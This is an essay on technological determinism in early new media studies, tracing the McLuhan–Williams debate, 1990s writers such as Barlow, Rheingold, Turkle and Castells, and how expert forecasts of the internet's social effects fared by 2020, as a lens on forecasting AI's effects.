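# Technological Determinism in Early New Media Studies and the Forecasting of AI's Social Effects

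## What does it mean to say that technology determines society?

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and is the main cause of social change; weaker versions attribute only the larger share of that change to technology. Karl Marx wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you the industrial capitalist. In *Does Technology Drive History?*, the historian Merritt Roe Smith (1994) credits that remark with launching the modern debate. The idea is common in ordinary speech and draws no comment, as when people say that the car made the suburb, but scholars mostly use the term as an accusation. In *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society*, Shaw Garlock reports the political theorist Langdon Winner's observation that much scholarship goes into discrediting determinism. Critics brought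 the charge against the writers who described hypertext, cyberspace and the early web in the 1990s, and it may apply equally to people who now forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to work, medicine and government. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the critic means by determinism, and critics have meant quite different things.

Television is a convenient example because two of the best-known writers on media, Marshall McLuhan and Raymond Williams, disagreed about it in print, and historians know a good deal about how it came into use.

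### Two claims and several kinds of determinism

The definition above joins a claim about where technologies come from with a claim about what they do once they exist. Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics*, included both in what he called naive determinism, the view that technology develops purely from an internal dynamic and then moulds society without any other influence intervening. A person can hold either claim alone. A historian might think that RCA, the American radio manufacturer, developed television for profit, and still think that the set changed family life in every country that bought it. Another might think that electronics was bound to produce television sooner or later, but that its effects depended on who ran the stations. Evidence about a technology's origins therefore does not settle what its effects are. Winner criticized the habit of tracing the power holders behind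 a technology and then assuming that this explains everything important. Taken literally, he wrote, that approach implies that technical things do not matter at all.

Scholars also grade determinism by strength. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, quote the communication scholar David Gunkel, who defines hard determinism as the view that technology is "the sufficient or necessary condition for social change" and soft determinism as the view that it is a key factor that may facilitate change. "Sufficient or necessary" covers two very different claims. If television were sufficient to weaken loyalty to political parties, it would do so wherever people owned sets. If it were only necessary, the change could not have happened without television, but it might also have required commercial stations or paid political advertising, which a government could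 have banned to prevent it. Only the claim of sufficiency implies that institutions cannot affect the outcome. Soft determinism is much easier to defend but harder to test, because a "key factor" can be of almost any size.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who contributed to Smith's collection, found three separate meanings in the literature:

- **Normative:** people have let technical standards such as efficiency replace political and moral judgement. A broadcaster who ranks programmes only by viewers per dollar would be an example.
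- **Nomological** (from the Greek for "law"): the laws of nature and the present state of technology together allow only one future. On this view the electronics of the 1920s led necessarily to the living-room set and to the kind of society that watches it.
- **Unintended consequences:** technologies have effects that nobody planned, as when the sale of television sets drew audiences away from cinemas.

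Bimber thought that only the nomological meaning should be called technological determinism. Standards of efficiency belong to a culture, and people can keep them or give them up. Unplanned effects show how poorly people foresee things, but they don't show that technology determined the outcome. His definition makes determinism a very strong doctrine, and few of the writers whom critics call determinists would accept it.

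Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, asked in 2008 what people use determinism for, and arrived at four kinds:

- **Justificatory:** someone defends a decision by calling the technology inevitable. A station owner dismisses local reporters and says that satellite television left no choice.
- **Descriptive:** a scholar reports that technology did in fact drive a change. A historian writes that television ended the mass political meeting.
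- **Methodological:** a researcher begins with the technology as a rule of procedure. A study of family life in the 1950s starts by asking which homes had a set.
- **Normative:** a critic holds that technical systems have grown too large and complex for society to control. No parliament, on this view, could now redirect television.

The justificatory kind matters even if determinism is false, because an owner who believes in it, or pretends to, still dismisses the reporters. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen argued that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has real consequences. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with their line.

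### McLuhan and Williams on television

Marshall McLuhan (1964) made the most famous version of the claim about effects in *Understanding Media*. His phrase "the medium is the message" means that a medium's personal and social consequences come from the new scale it introduces into human affairs, and hardly at all from what people send through it. His plainest example was the electric light. He wrote that it is a matter of indifference whether the light is used for brain surgery or night baseball. The railway likewise created new kinds of cities and work, whatever freight it carried.

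McLuhan called television a "cool" medium because it supplies little detail and leaves the viewer to fill in the rest. Radio, which supplies more, was "hot". He thought that filling in the television picture draws viewers into participation, and he expected this to pull an individualist, print-trained society back towards a tribal kind of involvement. In his view, television did this by changing the balance between the senses, below the level of opinion, so changing the programmes could not counter it. He called the belief that what counts is how people use a medium "the numb stance of the technological idiot".

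It is hard to say what evidence would count against this claim. The researcher Wilbur Schramm found areas that television had not yet reached and tested children's viewing preferences and vocabulary there. McLuhan dismissed the results because, he said, Schramm had measured content and had never studied the nature of the television image. McLuhan may have been right about that, but comparing places with and without television is the most obvious way to find out whether the medium has effects of its own, and he rejected it rather quickly.

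Raymond Williams, a British critic who, like McLuhan, had studied literature at Cambridge, at first responded warmly. *A crítica de Raymond Williams a Marshall McLuhan* (Barbosa, 2020), a history of the quarrel, quotes his 1964 review of McLuhan's previous book. Williams had "no real doubt" of its importance, but objected that print had become "the dramatic hero" of the story, a single cause in place of many. He was much harsher ten years later in *Television*.

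Williams argued that if a medium has the same effect whoever controls it and whatever content it carries, it makes no difference whether a ministry, an advertiser or a town council runs the station. Disputes about ownership, licences and programmes then become pointless, and people may as well "let the technology run itself". He added that the managers of existing broadcasting companies had, unsurprisingly, welcomed this conclusion.

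That complaint is about the doctrine's consequences, which could be unwelcome even if the doctrine were true. Williams had a better, factual argument. McLuhan had treated a technical possibility, instant transmission around the world, as a social fact, the "global village". Williams pointed out that, in practice, existing authorities select and control virtually everything that anyone transmits. In *The Technology and the Society*, the opening chapter of *Television*, Williams (1974) also saw nothing in the technology that made private sets in private homes inevitable. They were a choice, and in Nazi Germany the Party organised compulsory public listening to radio, with receivers in the streets.

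McLuhan partly recognized this, and some of his own examples are hard to reconcile with his thesis. He held that print had made France uniform and so prepared its revolution, but that in England the common law and Parliament were strong enough to stop print culture from taking complete hold. If old institutions could limit the influence of print, a broadcasting authority might limit that of television. He also warned that leasing "our eyes and ears and nerves" to commercial interests was like giving a company a monopoly on the earth's atmosphere, a worry that makes little sense if it doesn't matter who owns a medium.

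He answered Williams in a 1978 review, which Barbosa also quotes, writing that Williams, like everyone who writes books on media, treated programme content as the only source of effects. Barbosa agrees, but the accusation doesn't seem to fit a book that spends so much space on manufacturers, receivers and the financing of transmission. Barbosa's stronger criticism is that Williams explained how a technology came to be what it is but said much less about what follows from its use.

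Williams did not think, however, that society simply produces whatever technology it needs. He listed nine things that people might mean by "television has altered our world" and sorted them into two groups. Five are determinist, such as the claim that television's inherent properties altered our basic perceptions of reality. The other four treat television as a symptom of something else, for example by claiming that investors chose it as a profitable new machine for the home or that it exploited a passivity already latent in people. The two groups differ on what would have happened if nobody had invented television. A determinist must hold that certain social changes would not have occurred. Someone who regards television as a symptom will say that we "would still be manipulated or mindlessly entertained", only in some other way and perhaps less powerfully.

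Williams rejected both positions because both assume that research develops on its own, outside society, and produces inventions that then either transform social life or sit unused until someone finds a use for them. In his own history of television, people sought the technology with purposes already in mind. Inventors proposed devices for sending pictures by wire from 1842, and Paul Nipkow devised a scanning system in 1884. Yet very little money went into combining this scattered work, while the telegraph and electric power, which served trade, railways and industry, developed into full systems. Serious progress came in the 1920s, after manufacturers had built a market for small domestic radios. Television then copied radio's pattern of central transmitters and household sets.

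A determinist could reply that if technology had an internal logic, we would expect many inventors in different countries to converge on one device, as they did. Williams also noticed this convergence but attributed it to needs that industrial societies shared. We can't tell from the dates alone which reading is right, although the long wait for investment is easier to explain on Williams's reading.

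Williams also did not think that the people who pay for a technology get the result they want. Early in the industrial revolution, he wrote, Britain's ruling class decided to teach working people to read but not to write, so that they could follow instructions and study the Bible. But people who could read the Bible could also read the radical press. Williams therefore warned against replacing technological determinism with the idea of a "determined technology", one wholly fixed by the intentions behind it. He used "determine" to mean setting limits and exerting pressures. Capital and political power do this, but people still act in various ways within those limits or against them.

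Williams rejected technological determinism "in all its forms", but if determining means setting limits and exerting pressures, a technology can do that too. He gave an example himself. Anyone who can watch and listen to the people around them can follow television, whereas learning to read takes years of schooling, during which an authority can teach a good deal else. The amount of training a medium requires is a property of the medium, and it affects who can reach whom. A soft determinist could accept nearly everything in Williams's history and ask only that this property count as one of the pressures.

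Barbosa notes that McLuhan's work fell out of favour after his death and returned to favour in the 1990s with the internet. Potts (2008) thought that digital networks gave scholars reason to reconsider the theory that the main effects of media come from their intrinsic properties.

### From capability to social effect

Williams's history is closest to the tradition now called social shaping, which holds that social groups and organisations influence what a technology becomes and what it does. Like determinism, it comes in different strengths. Philip Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes strong social constructivism, which explains technical change through social processes alone, from mild social constructivism, which allows that the properties of devices also play a part. Social shaping here means roughly the mild version. In a particular case, it can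 be hard to tell apart from soft determinism. The two differ over how much weight to give social processes and the properties of devices, and evidence can bear on that.

Much of the influence works through institutions. An institution is an organisation or settled set of rules that directs behaviour, such as a hospital, a court, an insurer, a profession, a capital market, the BBC or the licence fee that paid for it. Williams connected institutions to technology by distinguishing "available technical devices" from a "working technology". A device becomes a working technology when it attracts investment and official permission, which happens more quickly when it suits the priorities of the groups that decide.

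Three further terms mark the stages in between. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Deployment is the use of a system by an organisation for a real task, under that organisation's rules. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or an economy after it has become available. Television went through comparable stages, and the dates show how far apart they can lie:

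| Stage | Television |
|---|---|
| Capability | The Bell System demonstrates transmission in 1927 |
| Deployment | Public services begin in Britain in 1936 and in the United States in 1939 |
| Diffusion | Rapid growth follows full investment in the late 1940s and early 1950s |
| Social effect | Changes in family life, politics and other media, which scholars still dispute |

A war and the price of early receivers each account for part of the delay. Neither had to do with what television could do in a demonstration. How widely television spreads does not determine its social effect either, since two countries can have the same number of sets and very different broadcasters.

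Forecasters often move from the top of this table to the bottom in one sentence. In the early 1970s cable television could already carry signals back from the home, and Williams judged that button-pressing equipment made voting by television "perfectly possible", given certain safeguards. To predict from this that cable would turn representative government into direct democracy, a forecaster would have had to assume three things that the engineering had no bearing on: that a cable company would pay for the extra equipment, that households would subscribe, and that a legislature would change the election law, probably against the interests of its own members.

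The determinist inference has the form "the technology can do X, so society will become Y". It leaves out the people and institutions that must fund, adopt and permit X. The forecast may still come true, either because they all agree to X or because competition between firms or states leaves them little room to refuse. But the forecaster has to argue for one of these separately, since showing that the technology can do X doesn't establish either.

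## Did early scholars of new media think technology decided social outcomes?

Early new media studies is the scholarship on hypertext, cyberspace, virtual communities and the web that appeared from about 1990 to the early 2000s. Its critics accused it of inferring social outcomes from technology alone and leaving out phone companies, governments and advertisers. People mostly remember the field that way. Uitermark, in *Reactionary Social Media*, recalls that early enthusiasts expected people to meet as equals in cyberspace, and that "commentators and academics" hoped social media would weaken the hold of states and corporations.

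The charge of technological determinism fits the commentators well, but it is harder to support against the academics, who wrote rather different things. This is partly because believing in determinism and overlooking institutions are separate faults, and several of the academics committed only one.

### The publicists

In 1995 John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, called the spread of networked computers the most transforming technological event since the capture of fire. In February 1996, after the United States legislated on internet content, he issued a "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". *The web as exception* (Stevenson, 2013) describes how the declaration portrayed the internet as free of the usual physical, social and cultural restraints on expression, and how Barlow predicted that the "Governments of the Industrial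 World" would soon lose their place in it. Barlow mentioned institutions only as obstacles that the technology would overcome.

Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was, if anything, more categorical. In *Being Digital* (1995) he compared the digital age to a force of nature that nobody could deny or stop, and expected it to decentralise, globalise, harmonise and empower. His view meets, or very nearly meets, Bimber's strict, nomological definition of determinism.

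Stevenson argues that such writers said so little about organisations because of what he calls the computational metaphor, the habit of describing minds, bodies and social ties as systems of information. If social life is essentially a flow of information, then geography, class and law look like artificial constraints on that flow, and a network that carries pure information should remove them. On this view, nobody needs to ask what a regulator will do, because people are leaving regulation behind.

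Stevenson traces the metaphor to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns. Wiener treated the enemy pilot and his aircraft as one system that exchanged information with its surroundings. The word "cyberspace" came from William Gibson's fiction of the early 1980s, in which corporations, governments and hackers fight to control the network. Within about ten years, enthusiasts were using the word to mean a space without barriers.

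Publicists are not always easy to tell from scholars, and employment is a poor test. Negroponte held a university post, while Howard Rheingold, the best-known writer on virtual communities, was a journalist and editor. The MIT professor Sherry Turkle introduces Rheingold in Edge's *Digerati* (1996), a set of profiles of prominent people in computing. A better test is whether a writer offers interviews, history or analysis that a reader could check and dispute. By that standard Rheingold belongs with the scholars, and later researchers have generally put him there.

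### The scholars' claims

George Landow, a professor of English at Brown University, advocated hypertext, which is text in linked blocks that readers can follow along many paths. In *Hypertext* (1992) he argued that it put into practice the claims of literary theorists such as Roland Barthes and Jacques Derrida that texts have no fixed centre and that readers help to make them. He predicted that readers would gain power at the author's expense, that students would depend less on their teachers, and that hypertext would continue a long trend of information technology spreading power more widely. In each prediction the cause is the link, because the author no longer controls the text when readers choose its order and, in some systems, add their own links and comments.

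Espen Aarseth, a scholar of digital literature, disputed even the account of what the technology could do. He pointed out in *Cybertext* (1997) that anyone can open a printed book at any page, whereas the reader of a literary hypertext can go only where the author has put a link. If an account of what a technology can do is doubtful, any prediction based on it is even more doubtful.

Landow did write about institutions, including copyright, access to the network and the way universities reward individual authorship, and he insisted on always asking which groups a technology empowers. But he mostly treated these as arrangements that hypertext would disrupt. He said less about how publishers and universities might decide which kind of hypertext people got, such as one in which readers could follow links but not add their own text.

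On identity, Turkle and the historian Mark Poster reached similar conclusions by different routes. Turkle, who trained in sociology and psychology, interviewed children and adults about their lives with computers. *Life on the Screen* (1995) draws heavily on players of MUDs, text-based worlds where many people act out invented characters together. She argued that moving between several characters, each in its own window on the screen, gave people a concrete experience of the self as multiple. In her account, work and family life were already pulling people into several roles, and the computer gave them something to think with, so it was not the only source of this idea of the self. The book names few institutions, but it does touch on the labour market. One college graduate with poor prospects told her that life in a MUD restored the middle-class standing they could not get in the economy.

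Poster argued from theory in an essay on "cyberdemocracy", where he wrote that the internet is less like a hammer than like Germany. Hammers drive nails without turning people into hammers, whereas Germany turns the people who live there into Germans. He concluded that asking how the internet affects existing political institutions misses the point, since it makes new kinds of people. This comes close to setting institutions aside on principle. But the comparison works against him, because Germany makes people German through schools, courts, broadcasters and citizenship law. Poster would have needed to say what plays their part online.

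Rheingold is the hardest of these writers to classify. *The Virtual Community* (1993) began with the WELL, a conferencing system in the San Francisco area that he used regularly. In it he wrote that wherever people get the technology they "inevitably" build communities with it, as microorganisms form colonies. The following year he was still explaining the power of virtual communities by what he took to be properties of the network. According to a summary by Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, his reasons were that any participant can reach any other, all have equal access to the system, and all media are turning digital.

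But Rheingold also wrote that the technology would not fulfil its democratic potential by itself, and that an informed population had to use it deliberately. Organisations appear throughout his cases. He gave chapters to Japan and to the French state's *télématique* network, and he described how Dave Hughes used his bulletin board (a computer that callers could dial into to read and leave messages) in Colorado. When planners in Colorado Springs proposed tighter rules on working from home, Hughes was the only person to testify against the change, and the planners postponed the decision for thirty days. Hughes posted the text on his board and wrote to two local newspapers inviting people to read it. About 250 extra callers read it within ten days. Many worked in large high-tech plants, where they printed the ordinance and passed round hundreds of copies. Rheingold presented this as a success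 for electronic democracy, but the board would have achieved little without the thirty-day delay, the newspapers and the employers' printers.

In "Disinformocracy", the tenth and last chapter of his book, Rheingold discussed what the enthusiasts were leaving out. He warned that virtual communities might revitalise democracy or might be "an attractively packaged substitute for democratic discourse". His example was Prodigy, an online service on which IBM and Sears had reportedly spent a billion dollars. Prodigy censored its members' messages, which kept out abuse but also stifled political argument. He also wrote that a fast and nearly universal network controlled by "a small number of commercial interests" would have dire political implications. He had raised similar concerns earlier. According to Elon University's archive of early predictions about the internet, he asked in January 1992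 whether electronic democracy would turn into "disinfotainment", a means of manufacturing public opinion in the service of power.

In *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996), the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells predicted a society organised around information networks, in which firms, cities and regions would prosper or decline depending on whether they were connected. He wrote near the beginning that "of course" technology does not determine society, and he called the dilemma of technological determinism probably a false problem, since a society cannot be understood without its tools. He discussed the Pentagon, Japan's industrial planners and the failure of Soviet industry, but put most emphasis on the restructuring of capitalist firms in the 1980s. He thought this restructuring had shaped the new technology as much as the technology had served it.

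Castells's account still has a determinist element. He held that the logic of networks outweighs the interests of the people who act through them, or as he put it, "the power of flows takes precedence over the flows of power". This gives the form of the network the causal role that cruder theories give to machinery. Livingstone (2005), in *Critical debates in internet studies*, quotes a milder version from Castells's later work, in which networks are old but have "taken on a new life in our time" through the internet.

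The German literary scholar Friedrich Kittler had no such reservations. *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter*, which appeared in German in 1986 and in English in 1999, opens with the claim that media determine our situation. He forecast that once films, music, phone calls and texts all reached the home through optical fibre as digital signals, the differences between media would disappear. But he immediately explained that the fibre was being laid because the Pentagon wanted cables that could handle the data of electronic warfare. He writes about armies and their budgets throughout his work but hardly mentions ordinary people who might use a medium for their own purposes.

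So Kittler embraced determinism and named the institution that was paying, while Turkle was hardly a determinist and mostly wrote about individuals.

### Wellman's first age of internet studies

The best-known criticism from inside the field came from Barry Wellman, a Toronto sociologist who had studied online communication since before the web. In *Studying Internet Studies Through the Ages*, Wellman (2008) divides the field's history into three ages. In the first, during the mid-1990s, "punditry rides rampant". The second began around 1998, when governments, companies and academics began to want systematic accounts, and researchers ran large surveys of who was online and what they did there. In the third, which was under way when he wrote, researchers had begun to explain the patterns as well as record them. Livingstone, who uses an earlier version of the scheme, puts the start of the second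 age a little later, around the dot-com crash.

Wellman found two faults in the writers of the first age, presentism and parochialism. Presentism is the belief that the world started anew with the internet, so that nothing earlier can teach us about it. Wellman and Milena Gulia answered it in 1999 by comparing the internet to the telegraph, the railway, the telephone, the car and the aeroplane, which had all connected people over distance without abolishing community. Parochialism is the assumption that we can understand what happens online by looking only at what happens online. A parochial observer of an online discussion group would conclude that its members are equals because nobody can see their clothes or job titles. Wellman would ask who could afford the computer, who had the education to write with confidence, and whether the members also met at work.

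He had seen this parochial habit among engineers before pundits adopted it. At a 1992 conference on software for group work, he protested that people don't live in small closed groups and that they combine computer messages with meetings, phone calls and faxes. He recalls that the audience listened politely and then went back to writing applications.

Presentism and parochialism are both distinct from determinism. McLuhan, for example, was a determinist but not a presentist, since his history of media went back thousands of years. Parochialism, however, makes determinism almost unavoidable. A researcher who looks only at the screen sees only software as a cause, and so cannot include the employer, the phone bill or the law in the explanation, even when they account for most of the outcome.

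Wellman's account is weaker evidence of technological determinism among scholars than it looks. The two people he quotes from the first age are Barlow and Jim Hightower, a Texas broadcaster who feared that computers would cut people off from one another. Neither was an academic. Wellman says that "many analysts" made the same mistakes but names none of them. His own articles of 1997 and 1999, though written out of frustration, show that other views were in print at the time.

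In his foreword to *Critical Cyberculture Studies* (Silver and Massanari, 2006), Steve Jones, who founded the Association of Internet Researchers, noted that most of the work at its conferences concerned the internet's social impacts. Few people studied the underlying protocols and standards, although the internet exists because organisations agreed on them. Someone who studies impacts need not be a determinist, but the word implies that technology acts on society, and impacts were still the main topic in a field that had supposedly left punditry behind.

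### A survey of the books

Wellman wrote as a participant, but four researchers at the University of Groningen have since tried to examine the literature more systematically. Fridzema's *Database intellectual books on the internet 1994-2006* (2024) lists books from ten academic publishers, including MIT, Routledge, Sage and several university presses, found with the keywords "internet", "web", "virtual" and "digital". It records each book's editions, translations, length and citation count as of June and July 2023.

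The team then read this corpus at several scales, a method they took from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. They used computation to find patterns across the whole set, skimmed and searched it, and read the ten most relevant books closely. In the University of Groningen Library's *Open access publication in the spotlight* (2024), Nathalie Fridzema names five of the ten: Rheingold's *The Virtual Community*, Tim Berners-Lee's *Weaving the Web*, Janet Abbate's *Inventing the Internet*, Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* and Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*.

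In *Revolutionary Discourses from the Past*, Fridzema, Aasman and colleagues (2024) report that early scholars of new media often used a rhetoric of radical transformation and promoted a digital utopianism, "consciously or unconsciously", while also presenting critical views. An earlier conference abstract, *Revolutionary Discourses in a Time Capsule* (Fridzema, Aasman and colleagues, 2023), grouped Rheingold and Turkle with Negroponte and stressed their utopianism and faith in technical solutions, without mentioning their critical passages.

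Fridzema's example of a critical passage is Rheingold's final chapter, which she reads as an early warning about misinformation and disinformation. Her reading is fair but incomplete. Rheingold was at least as worried about the network's owners as about false stories that strangers spread online, which is probably what readers today take "disinformation" to mean. He drew on the argument that public relations had turned public opinion into something to manufacture, and he feared that whoever controlled the network would manufacture it.

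The finding shows that utopian and critical writing appeared together in the books that lasted, but it is weaker evidence of what a typical scholar thought in 1995. Citations counted in 2023 favour books that later readers still found useful, and the ten include works by Abbate and Turner, who were historians of the internet and its culture rather than forecasters. Turner published in 2006, when historians could already study the early excitement as part of the past. A sample like this tends to make the period look more self-critical than it was.

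### Critics and historians of the time

Some contemporaries disputed the idea that technology decided social outcomes. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron of the University of Westminster described a faith that combined hippie libertarianism with free-market economics. Its followers believed that information technology would liberate everyone and make government obsolete. Barbrook and Cameron replied that this technology was, to a considerable extent, a government project. The American state had paid for the early internet and much of the computer industry, and the French state had got its population online years earlier by giving away Minitel terminals.

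Langdon Winner, writing in 1997, called the same outlook cyberlibertarianism and listed technological determinism as its first element. He objected especially that its advocates conflated the freedom of individuals with the freedom of very large firms, as if leaving a telephone company unregulated would also empower its customers. Both attacks were aimed mainly at *Wired* magazine, Negroponte, the futurist Alvin Toffler and their circle, and only incidentally at people like Landow or Turkle.

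Martin Lister and colleagues introduced students to the argument in *New Media: A Critical Introduction* (2003). They warned that the phrase "new media" itself implies progress, and they revisited the debate between McLuhan and Williams. They thought Williams's position had become the orthodoxy in media studies and that digital technology gave reason to ask again what effects a medium's physical properties have, so they did not simply side with him.

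The historians identified the organisations involved. In *Inventing the Internet* (1999) Abbate compared two independent inventions of packet switching, the technique of cutting messages into small blocks that travel separately. Paul Baran, at the American RAND Corporation, wanted a military network that would survive a nuclear attack, while Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wanted interactive computing that would help British industry. They had much the same idea but worked for institutions with different aims and budgets, and it was the American military that built a national network.

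In *The imaginary of Internet*, Flichy traces the American funding in more detail. In 1966 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research arm of the Defense Department, agreed to link the seventeen computing centres it was working with. Robert Taylor, who ran its computing office, argued that sharing machines would save the agency from constantly buying new ones for each university department. IBM and Control Data also had network projects, but theirs ran only on their own equipment and were shaped like a star, with a privileged centre. ARPA's researchers needed to connect machines from rival makers, so they designed a network that could. The openness that later writers treated as a natural property of networks was therefore one buyer's requirement, at a time when computer manufacturers preferred networks limited to their own machines.

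Flichy also shows that the predictions were older than the web. In 1968, Taylor and his predecessor J. C. R. Licklider described a system that their own agency was paying for. They wrote that people would form online communities "not of common location, but of common interest", and that life would be happier for those who joined them.

In the 1960s, computers symbolised bureaucracy and the military. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), Turner traced the network of people who made them seem liberating. He explains the change through Stewart Brand, who published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for hippie communes, co-founded the WELL in 1985 and moved easily among engineers, journalists and corporate consultants. Turner argues that identifiable people and organisations produced the determinism of the 1990s.

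All three histories are about the origins of the internet or of the enthusiasm for it. They don't settle how the internet would affect politics or identity, so a reader could accept all of Abbate's history and still defend Poster's view.

### Peters's objection

John Durham Peters, a media historian at Yale, thinks the word "determinism" has done more harm than the doctrine. In *You Mean My Whole Fallacy Is Wrong*, Peters (2017) groups it with other terms, mostly ending in "-ism", that academics use for doctrines almost nobody professes. The label lets critics dismiss a person without discussing what he wrote, and Peters quotes Geoffrey Winthrop-Young's remark that calling someone a technodeterminist is like saying he enjoys strangling cute puppies.

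Peters bases his argument on a history of the term. The earliest use he found is from 1925, when the sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes assured readers that he was, "of course", not defending such a theory. Peters takes that "of course" as a telltale sign, and Castells used the same two words seventy years later. In the 1930s the label was associated with the economist Thorstein Veblen. It became attached to McLuhan in 1964, when the sociologist Thelma McCormack reviewed *Understanding Media*. Peters thinks this caused lasting confusion, because McLuhan was both a determinist and a careless scholar, and people concluded that large claims about technology are careless scholarship.

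Peters thinks the charge of technological determinism is fully justified against engineers and Silicon Valley writers who treat people as obstacles, but he has trouble finding serious scholars who deserve it. He defends Kittler, whose histories are full of doctors, generals, poets, businesses and wars, and he reads Kittler's slogan that media determine our situation as a provocation aimed at sentimental humanists. He also argues that explanation means showing how one thing led to another, so a researcher who refuses to say that a technology led to anything has given up on explaining its effects. The historian Thomas Misa had already complained in 1994 that researchers doing small-scale studies of how society shapes technology often fail to ask whether the technology then influences anything. Sterne reports a similar worry from Leah Lievrouw, a scholar of new media, that the opponents of determinism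 won so completely that attention swung too far the other way.

Much of Peters's argument is persuasive, but he is too kind to Kittler. Even if Kittler meant to provoke, a theory in which users never alter a medium's effects makes a prediction that could be wrong. Rheingold, who wrote the chapter on Prodigy, does not belong on Peters's list of people who might proudly call themselves determinists. The label is also useful when a critic identifies the step an argument leaves out, as Barbrook and Cameron did with state funding.

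Peters suggests that all the complaints may come down to an old rule against mistaking a necessary condition for a sufficient one. By that rule, the charge of determinism is largely right about Barlow and Negroponte. A weaker form of it applies to Landow and Poster, because they went from the structure of a medium to its effects on power and the self with too little in between. Kittler invited the charge, while for Castells it applies only to his claims about the logic of networks. Turkle and Rheingold wrote some determinist sentences in books that mostly argue otherwise.

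The complaint about institutions applies more widely. Even the scholars who took organisations seriously tended to name the ones that had created the technology, above all the American military, which no longer ran the internet by 1995. The advertisers, investors and telephone companies that would pay for the web and set its terms were harder to see. Among the writers on community and identity, only Rheingold devoted a chapter to their early-1990s counterparts.

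## How did forecasts of the internet's social effects turn out?

The people who collected early forecasts of the internet mostly chose not to judge their accuracy. The largest collection, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, holds more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995, including Rheingold's worry about "disinfotainment". Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon, compiled it in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. They spent eight months searching for the names of 200 prominent internet people in books, newspapers and search engines, and recorded any prediction they found, whoever had made it. Elon University admits that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are slightly over-represented, because both wrote whole books of predictions. The compilers did not mark any prediction right or wrong because they thought it was too soon to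 judge most of them.

Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, studied a smaller set of 244 predictions from the American press of 1993 to 1995, mainly from *Wired* and *The New York Times*. They used the method Ithiel de Sola Pool devised for old predictions about the telephone, which separates claims about how people will use a technology from claims about how society will change. They also declined to grade the predictions, because most were too vague to measure. *Time* magazine's board of economists, for example, said the internet would "transform nearly everything, mostly for good". Book and Frontani still concluded that the successes far outweighed the omissions. But their most specific examples of success, buying books and airline tickets online, are about how people use the internet rather than how society changed.

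### Eight predictions about 2020

Elon and the Pew Research Center began asking experts about the future of the internet in 2004, and in four rounds between 2005 and 2011 they asked about life in 2020. *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) compares those forecasts on eight topics with what had happened by 2020.

| Asked in | Statement about 2020 | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
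| 2009–10 | The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 81% agreed | Evidence on both sides |
| 2009–10 | Online cooperation has made institutions much more efficient and responsive | 72% agreed | Mixed |
| 2005–06 | Anyone anywhere can get mobile access very cheaply | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, very unequal prices |
| 2007–08 | People are more tolerant, largely because of the internet | 56% disagreed | Signs of polarisation |
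| 2007–08 | Knowledge workers have willingly merged work and private time | 56% agreed | Largely true, helped by the pandemic |
| 2005–06 | English has displaced some other languages | 57% disagreed | Doubters somewhat right |
| 2011 | Technology firms must protect users from repressive governments | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite |
| 2005–06 | Virtual reality makes many people more productive and some addicted | 56% agreed | Not yet |

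The most popular prediction, about the internet's effect on intelligence, is also the hardest to check, because intelligence has no standard definition. Experts had to choose between a statement that people online "become smarter and make better choices" and one that Google makes us stupid. By 2020 a research overview in *World Psychiatry* had found some support for each: heavy use might damage attention, but searching also lets people go beyond what they have learned. Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had taken the optimistic side, told the reviewers that he had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion. He blamed Facebook far more than Google, which suggests that the problem was a particular kind of product rather than access to information.

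On institutions, Vogels and colleagues reported that governments had become more responsive in most countries by 2019, while most Americans doubted that their own elected officials were responsive. Neither finding shows what the internet contributed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher, had predicted that the replacement of industrial-age institutions would be well under way by 2020. He was surprised by how slowly it had gone and asked to extend his forecast by ten years.

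Engineers could deliver only part of the mobile prediction. About 93% of the world's people lived within range of a 3G network or better by 2020, but only 53.6% used the internet in 2019. A gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, less than 600 miles away. Some of the experts had warned in 2005 that profit-driven companies would build the networks and that companies without competitors might keep prices unaffordably high.

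The doubters were probably right about tolerance, though the review doesn't establish it. The statement included measures of tolerance, such as violence, sectarian strife and hate crimes, but Vogels and colleagues did not track any of these over time. They cited a count of more than 1,000 American hate groups and research on extreme videos on YouTube.

Christine Boese, a digital strategist, was one of the doubters. She had expected the internet to drive people to extremes, but she told the reviewers that what followed still astonished her. She was working at CNN's Headline News in 2006 when it gave a prime-time programme to Glenn Beck, a combative radio host. In her view, cable channels and personalised feeds then brought the style of online quarrels into ordinary living rooms. She had got the direction right but, despite working in television, had not foreseen what media companies would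 do.

The reviewers called the merging of work and private time "indisputably true". But the statement was that workers would do this willingly and be better off. In 2020 many were working from home because a pandemic had closed their offices, so the prediction was at best correct for the wrong reason.

These results are weak evidence about forecasters in general. The experts chose to take part, and Vogels and colleagues say that the results cannot be projected to anyone else. The four rounds contained 33 sets of scenarios, and readers are not told why these topics were picked. An 81% majority also does not show how confident each person was. Most statements combined several claims, so one false claim made the whole statement false, which favoured whoever disagreed. This may help explain why two of the majority's better results, on tolerance and on English, came from doubting the statements.

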